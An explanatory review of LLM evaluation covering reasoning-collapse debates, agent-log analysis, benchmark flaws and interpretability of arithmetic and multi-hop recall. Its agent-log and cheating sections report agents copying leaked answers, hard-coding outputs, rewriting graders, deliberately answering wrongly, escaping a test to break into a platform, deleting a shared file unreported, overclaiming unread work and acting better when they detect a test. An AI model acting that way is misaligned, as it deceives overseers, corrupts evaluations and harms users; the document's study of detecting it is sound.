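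*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this puzzle and three others. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move meant the whole solution was marked wrong. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

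*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, argues that the test itself caused some of the failures. Writing out a move takes about 10 tokens, and the models were limited to at most 64,000. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, but 13 need about 82,000, so no model could have written out the full solution for 13 or more disks. Some models stopped early, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long.

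Another puzzle, River Crossing, had a worse flaw. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The study included these impossible puzzles and counted every response to them as a failure, even if the model correctly recognised that there was no solution.

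Shojaee and colleagues later removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and their main result held. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, when their output was still far below the token limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after only 40 or 50 moves. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early on their own, but stopping early can't explain an illegal move near the start.

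Later tests also suggest that output length was not the main problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Hanoi puzzle a few moves at a time, and it still struggled once there were about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a Hanoi test in which no answer hit the token limit. The critics were largely right about River Crossing, however. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four people. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

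None of this shows that the models didn't know the rule for the Tower of Hanoi. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. They may have remembered the program, which is a standard textbook example. But Apple's researchers found that giving models the solution method in the prompt didn't help. If a model fails at the same point even when it's given the rule, the problem is probably carrying out the rule.

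Small errors can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. If each of 10,000 tokens has a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole answer has only a 37% chance. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation fits real results poorly, because a model's errors are not independent. They propose a formula with two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of ways q in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, the accuracy a on a task of length c is

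a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy falls from 98% at length 50 to 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400, even though the model stays the same. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models. It mostly fitted well but failed completely in one case. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

Long tasks without tools remain difficult for newer models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that two leading models still failed on deep logic-circuit problems when they had to solve them in text, and that letting them write and run code largely prevented these failures. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded such tools because they wanted to measure the model's own reasoning. That choice is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how accurately a model carries out many steps, but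 poor if it is meant to measure whether the model knows how to solve the puzzle.

A better test would distinguish choosing the wrong move from losing track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) does this by giving models the Hanoi strategy and asking for the position of the disks after every move as well as the move itself. In one version, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so errors can't come from misremembering earlier moves.

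## What do agents' logs show about how tasks were passed?

When a model solves the Tower of Hanoi in text, it produces a list of moves that a program can check one by one. An agent's work is harder to follow because, to fix one bug, it may search a project's files, install software, run tests and edit the code hundreds of times before it submits anything. Most agent benchmarks report only whether the submission passed, and the steps that led to it are recorded in the agent log.

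### What an agent log contains

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a log into three parts.

- **Inputs:** everything the agent has before it acts, such as the task, its rules, the list of tools and any standing instructions from the model's developer.
- **Execution:** the loop of reasoning, actions and results, including error messages.
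- **Outputs:** the final submission and its grading, including the grader's instructions and decision.

If an agent opens a file called `solution.txt`, the execution record shows that it did, but testers need the agent's inputs to tell whether the task allowed it. These inputs can be hard to reconstruct because some come from the benchmark, some from the model's developer and some from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and prompts.

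An agent's final report is a poor substitute for its log. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared the reports and logs of 12 agents that were asked to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user this, and it often claimed to have read everything.

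The longer a task is, the weaker its score is as evidence of what an agent did. If each action had a 1% chance of turning up a leaked answer, an agent would find one in about 10% of ten-action tasks but 95% of 300-action tasks. Training may also make agents more likely to use what they find. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that a model can learn an unintended solution that earns a high reward, known as reward hacking, and may bring that habit to a test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* links tasks into chains to imitate longer work and leaves natural shortcuts in them, such as skipping a verification step. Thirteen models exploited these shortcuts at rates ranging from 0% to 13.9%.

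### Passes without the intended skill

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from organisations that test models. In several of the cases they collected, agents looked up the answer. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across several benchmarks, agents had to answer factual questions by researching online. Some found the benchmark's own dataset on a public site, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for testing AI systems, and copied the answers. Unlike contamination, this can happen even when the answers are not in the model's training data.

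Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, asks agents to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that some agents got the exact flags from write-ups online. On SWE-bench, agents could reach a later version of the project through its change history and see how the developers had fixed the bug.

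Other agents satisfied the grader without doing the task. CAISI and METR saw agents return hard-coded outputs. For example, if a program is tested on finding the tenth prime number, a hard-coded solution returns 29 without calculating it. METR also found agents that rewrote the evaluation code so that it would always report success. On the leaderboard, one agent that was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper read the accompanying text files instead of running the scripts.

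Some of these agents showed competence at web research by finding write-ups, but a hacking benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can hack.

Reading logs can also correct a first impression of what agents were trying to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes this as an attempt to find the test's answers. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and concluded in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

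### Failures that don't reflect a missing skill

Logs also show that some scores are too low. In many evaluations, tool-use errors account for half or more of failed tasks. Some of these errors are the agent's fault, but others come from the test environment. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce scientific results, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

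An agent may also fail a task it is able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that one model had used the answer-submission tool to refuse about 30% of its tasks, and that the scoring counted these refusals as failed attempts. Apollo Research found cases in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score on science questions would count against it, so it should answer some of them wrongly.

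### The airline benchmark with 25 faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues examined one benchmark, τ-bench Airline, in detail. It has 50 tasks in which an agent plays a customer service representative. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document.

The usual score is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts at task i and succeeds in cᵢ of them, the estimate over T tasks is

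pass^k = (1/T) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b attempts from a. The measure is strict. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt passes five in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The researchers had logs from 13 agents, including ones based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse than the others. They used these tasks to write grading instructions, then had two LLM judges read the logs and decide whether each result deserved to count as correct. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

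Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors. In one of these, a mismatch in data types made the grader reject correct actions. Excluding the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

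These averages imply that the agents' pass^5 on the faulty tasks was 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0), which is consistent with many of those tasks being nearly impossible to pass. But removing any set of tasks with very low scores would raise the average, and the researchers had used low scores to decide where to look first. The errors they documented are therefore better evidence that the tasks were faulty than the size of the increase is.

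A separate check by a team at Amazon supports most of Kirgis and colleagues' findings. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks as faulty, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also listed. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (Cohen's kappa = 0.64), and their disagreement on the other nine shows that even careful readers can disagree about whether a task is faulty.

The corrected score still omits some information an employer would want, such as how easily customers can persuade an agent to break the airline's policy. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer tried to do this. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

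### Would better benchmarks be enough?

One could argue that testers should fix the benchmarks instead of reading the logs. An airline benchmark with a correct answer key would not need 25 exclusions, and an agent with no internet access can't look up a flag. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks must be secure by design. They provide a checklist based on eight recurring kinds of flaw, and BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for ways to cheat.

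This should prevent many of the known exploits. But Wang and colleagues derived their eight kinds of flaw from past incidents, so somebody first had to notice what the agents had done. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even rigorous evaluators can't foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks with loosely defined success. The two approaches work best together, since testers who find an exploit in a log can block it in the next version of the benchmark.

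Another approach is to plant shortcuts in the tasks and have a program record when an agent uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a well-known set of coding and command-line tasks. This avoids relying on people or LLM judges, both of which Efroni considers potentially unreliable, but it can't count shortcuts that nobody planted.

### From incidents to rates

A few striking logs can show that something happens, but not how much it affects a score. Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps.

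1. Decide what the analysis is for. A tester who wants to know whether an agent ever deletes a database can tolerate false alarms, because a person can check the few logs flagged. A tester who wants to estimate a rate has to worry about false alarms and missed cases alike.
2. Make sure the logs contain what the question requires. No one can judge whether an agent broke the rules without seeing the rules.
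3. Start from a broad question, such as whether the agent cheated, and read examples until it becomes a list of specific conditions. Then check the judge against people's labels, using logs that played no part in writing the list.
4. Work out how the behaviour relates to passing and failing.

Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, and someone reading the logs finds that it looked up the answer in 50 of those attempts.

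| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the answer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No lookup found | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The first step is to calculate how often lookups occur in passes and in failures. The agent looked up the answer in 40 of its 100 passes and 10 of its 100 failures. If all 50 lookups had been in failed attempts, they would not have raised the score. METR saw a case of this kind, in which o3 searched for a solution leaked in a task's metadata but didn't find it.

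The risk ratio compares the chance of passing with and without the behaviour:

risk ratio = (40/50) / (60/150) = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

Attempts with a lookup were twice as likely to pass as those without one. As with self-correction in reasoning traces, task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since famous tasks have more write-ups and may also be easier. With enough logs, researchers can adjust statistically for the task and the agent, but Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment.

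The score is also uncertain. The agent passed 100 of its 200 attempts (50%), but only 60 (30%) without a lookup. It might have passed some of the other 40 without the lookup too. It passed 40% of the 150 attempts in which it made no lookup. At the same rate, it would have passed 20 of the 50 lookup attempts, for a score of 40%.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports both an observational and a controlled comparison of agents that can see each other's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, a risk ratio of 22. In another experiment, agents began a new problem with no record of earlier work. Of those who had previously seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. This ratio is only about 2.2, but it is better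 evidence that seeing accepted cheats causes cheating, because the experiment controlled what the agents had seen. Logs of agent teams therefore need to include whatever the agents could read from one another.

### Can models read the logs?

A single task can take an agent between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, far more than anyone could read. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do the reading. They built four "scanners", each of which prompts a model to look for one type of flaw:

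- the agent can get at the answer;
- tools or websites that the task needs are broken;
- the task doesn't specify the format of the answer;
- the agent can pass by guessing.

Five people graded 770 logs while the team developed the scanners, and another 742 to test the scanners. They used a scale from 0, for no evidence of a flaw, to 3, for a flaw that affects whether agents pass. Clear flaws were rare in the development logs, so the team also altered some tasks to create clear flaws, but it did not do this for the test.

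In five widely used benchmarks, the scanners found flaws that people then confirmed, including some that random manual checks would probably have missed. They also missed some flaws, and their accuracy varied substantially between benchmarks, types of flaw and scanning models. A scanner that works well on one benchmark therefore needs testing again before anyone relies on it for another. The test may also slightly overestimate the scanners' accuracy, because the people who graded the test logs could see the scanners' output.

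An imperfect scanner can help rule out widespread problems if it checks enough logs. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's logs contain a flaw and the scanner catches half of them. Each log then has a 2.5% chance of being correctly flagged, and the chance of finding nothing in 120 logs is 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. Mohl and colleagues therefore recommend checking at least 120 logs with a scanner, or 75 with human graders, whom they assume to catch 80% of flaws. Finding nothing in that many logs is good evidence that fewer than 5% are flawed, though some may still be.

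The airline study gives more exact figures for two judges. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that people also judged faulty, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 of 50 | 23 of 25 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 of 50 | 24 of 25 | 73% | 96% |

Both judges are useful for flagging tasks for people to check, but neither is accurate enough to estimate the error rate alone. GPT-5's flags would give an error rate of 70% instead of 50%.

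Critics argue that using models to judge logs repeats the original problem, because someone then has to evaluate the judge, and so on. Judging logs this way can also be expensive. Kirgis and colleagues answer that checking a log for a specific behaviour is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still judge logs competently. They add that a judge reads each log only a few times, whereas rerunning the agent means paying for every step again.

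An LLM judge's verdict on an agent's log is convincing when it concerns a concrete action, such as opening a forbidden file. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks that were easy to cheat on, then checked an LLM judge against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection very little. Verdicts are less convincing when the judge has to decide whether an unusual solution respects the spirit of the task. Models that overlook flawed reasoning when the answer is right may be similarly lenient towards an agent that passed. Having people check a sample of logs avoids the need for an endless series of judges checking one another, but the sample has to include logs that the judge cleared.

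### How often do current agents cheat?

Published cheating rates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) studied 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 logs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the NIST figure is a share of all logs, not of passes, and the models were different.

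Models cheated less when they were told not to. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, so a tester who watched only for searches would have overestimated the improvement.

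In July 2026, AISI published how often five OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Reading their chains of thought didn't catch every case either. AISI has people check the logs behind its published scores to make sure cheating hasn't affected them.

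In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched that month. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that InternetUA reported.

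| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. This matters to anyone who uses agents, but it is different from inflating a benchmark score. The figures also compare models at a single point in time, so they are only indirect evidence that cheating has declined.

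*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports less reassuring early results from HoneyBench, a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is developing from tasks with tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan reports the same rate for both models, so the rate of cheating evidently depends on the tasks as well as the model.

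Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the HoneyBench tasks. In the others, graders flagged some of its runs. peralice at first suspected false alarms because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded legitimate, but a closer reading showed that the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported by enough to change what the solution did. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader in a coding task that Goodhart Labs had not designed as a trap. On this limited evidence, peralice thinks Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and is mainly better at avoiding obvious traps.

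In an experiment on a task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% to 53%). These results come from a couple of days' work, and the comparison covers a single task.

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test logs will understate how often it cheats elsewhere. Anthropic has looked for signs of such detection inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company's audit linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of logs from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.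 A simple way to start measuring the effect is to run the same tasks with and without a line that announces the test, as peralice did.

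## What computations inside the model produce answers?

An agent log records what an agent did, but not how the model computed each step. If a model answers 36 + 59 with "95" and no written working, the whole calculation happened in its activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal computation, try to find out whether the model remembered the sum, calculated it as a pupil would or used some other method.

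Most of this research concerns two kinds of component found in every layer of a language model. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for example from "36" to the equals sign. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position separately, using thousands of units called neurons. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task.

### From finding information to tracing a path

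A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B to pick the answers to short arithmetic problems from 1,000 possibilities. The probes were accurate only at the last position in the text, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the model seems to produce the answer there.

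Activation patching shows whether a component matters. Nikankin and colleagues used it as follows.

1. They chose a problem that the model solved, "226 − 68 =", and another with a different answer, "21 + 17 =". The answers are 158 and 38.
2. They ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and stored the output of each component.
3. They ran it on "226 − 68 =" and recorded the probabilities of 158 and 38.
4. They ran "226 − 68 =" again, but replaced one component's output with the stored output from "21 + 17 =". The rest of the forward pass continued from there.
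5. They measured how much the two probabilities had changed.
6. They repeated this for the other components and positions, and averaged the results over many problems.

If r is the original answer (158), r′ is the other answer (38), and P and P* are the probabilities before and after the replacement, the effect is

E = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)].

Suppose that replacing one MLP's output lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.02. The effect is ½ × (19 + 2) = 10.5. A component that plays no part in the calculation would have an effect of 0.

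MLPs mattered more than attention heads. Only a few heads were important, and each copied information from one position to the final one. When the researchers replaced the output of every component outside this circuit with its average over many problems, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

Patching shows which components matter, but not what they compute. An attribution graph is meant to trace the path from input to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that imitates Claude's MLPs with 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each raised or lowered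 the others. The researchers removed the weak connections, then grouped and labelled related features by hand.

A graph is more detailed than a patching result, but it isn't stronger evidence on its own, because it describes the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat it as a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

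### Adding on a clock

The best-understood mechanism comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2. In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues found that such networks learned to solve new addition problems when they represented numbers as points on a circle. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how the networks could use the circle to add.

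On a clock with p hours, the number n is at the angle 2πn/p. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. A network that stores the cosine and sine of each angle can add two angles, x and y, with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Researchers call this the Clock algorithm. Nobody programmed it into the networks, and few people would add numbers this way, but it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers on the clock. Some small networks learned a different method, called Pizza, so even a task this simple doesn't determine which method a network learns.

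Language models seem to use something similar for ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (numbers set in training) on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number a approximately as a helix, a curve that goes round while also moving forward. Its coordinates are a itself and, for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100,

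cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

The helix has nine coordinates. The numbers 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle with period 10 because they have the same last digit, but they are at different points on the circle with period 100 and along the straight line through the helix.

To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with one number changed. They replaced the activations for the changed number with either the real activations for the original number or an approximation of them, and measured how much the score for the original answer rose. The real activations raised it by 8.34, and the helix, which uses nine values, by 7.21. A standard statistical summary that also used nine values raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. Removing the helix from the activations hurt the model's performance about as much as removing all the information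 they contained about the number.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, although they suspect it uses identities like the one above. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, so the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that model uses.

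### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied some of the same models and came to a different conclusion. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than by using a single algorithm or remembering every answer.

Researchers found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern. For example, one was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, along with those of 30 other numbers. If another neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both, and neurons that respond to other patterns can separate these three.

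An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't collapse, partly because each problem involved several rules.

These rules also help explain the model's errors. The researchers compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On the wrong ones, the relevant neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, though there were no fewer of them. A model can therefore have suitable rules for a problem and still get it wrong because the rules don't support the right answer strongly enough.

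The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be using the helix's circle with period 2, and a neuron that responds to a range could be using its straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's important neurons as combinations of periodic waves. When these approximations replaced the real neurons, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons work together as one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic patterns as only part of the mechanism.

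Where the method stops working matters more to a tester. GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones, so a high score on two-digit sums would be weak evidence about three-digit sums, even if the model used a general method below 100. Nikankin and colleagues also chose only problems in which each number fitted in a single token. Models that split numbers into digits must use at least some different steps, and might use a method closer to written addition.

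### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by combining features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" into one for a sum near 92. The other determines the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate another that works like an entry in a table of single-digit sums, which leads to an answer ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

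The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. But when they traced the answer in this longer prompt, they found the same features as before for estimating the sum's size and determining its last digit.

The model's explanation was partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9. Its claim to have carried appears false, because the attribution graph shows no carrying step. Attribution graphs are incomplete, however, so a missing step is weaker evidence than one that appears. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. Anyone who classified the model's strategy from its explanation would have recorded ordinary written addition.

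The model's actual method of addition is unfamiliar, but the model also uses parts of it outside simple sums. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was active too in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model predict the year 1995. The journal's volume numbers rise by one each year, so the model could reach the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Memorising "36 + 59 = 95" would not explain why the model uses the same feature in all these places.

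### Does the model retrieve the middle fact?

Many benchmark questions require a model to combine facts. For example, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas takes two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Texas is the bridge between Dallas and Austin. A model could answer correctly without using the bridge if it had often seen "Dallas" and "Austin" in the same texts.

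The attribution graph for this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The other went directly from Dallas to Austin. To test whether the Texas step affected the answer, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found using a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

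This is strong evidence that the model used the middle fact, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. According to *ADAG* (2026), other researchers found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The paper introduces a way to group and describe the features in such graphs automatically.

Lindsey and colleagues found a comparable middle step when a model answered a medical question. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. It had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fitted another of its candidate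 diagnoses.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) contrasts this route, which it says resembles understanding, with a superficial one. For a test of diagnosis, finding this route is better evidence than the right answer alone. But the example was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues say the model generally seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some less clinically sound than others.

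### Hopping too late

A few traced examples can't show how often models retrieve the bridge. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied this process using 82,020 two-hop questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" Here the bridge is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono.

They first removed questions that a model could answer from incomplete wording. For example, if a model answered "Yoko Ono" when asked for only "the spouse of the performer" or "the spouse of Imagine", it didn't need to know both who performed "Imagine" and who that performer's spouse was. This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The share was probably higher among questions the models answered correctly, since they could answer all the removed questions even with part of the wording missing.

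Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge with a method called Patchscopes. They took the activations at the word "Imagine" and inserted them into a different prompt, which listed names with short descriptions. The model then continued the list. If it wrote about John Lennon, the activations contained the bridge.

The study covered six models from the Llama and Pythia families. This method found the bridge in 46% to 75% of the cases that the models answered correctly. These percentages are probably too low, because the method can miss information. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5. One would expect this order if the model looked up one fact and then the other.

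Biran and colleagues selected questions that a model got wrong although it answered correctly about each fact separately. Using Patchscopes, they still found the bridge in 41% to 78% of these cases. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared on average three layers later than when the model answered correctly. The researchers suggest that models sometimes retrieve the bridge too late, after the layers that could have supplied the next fact.

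To test this, they took activations from a later layer and put them back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use the early layers. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position in the text. However, a case counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has up to 496 combinations, so some of the successes may be luck. In two of the six models, the bridge also appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases, rather than later.

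*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises later work suggesting a similar problem, where models retrieve the right bridge entity but their higher layers often don't use it. A wrong answer to a two-hop question is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks either fact.

The step-by-step account doesn't fit longer chains as well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6.

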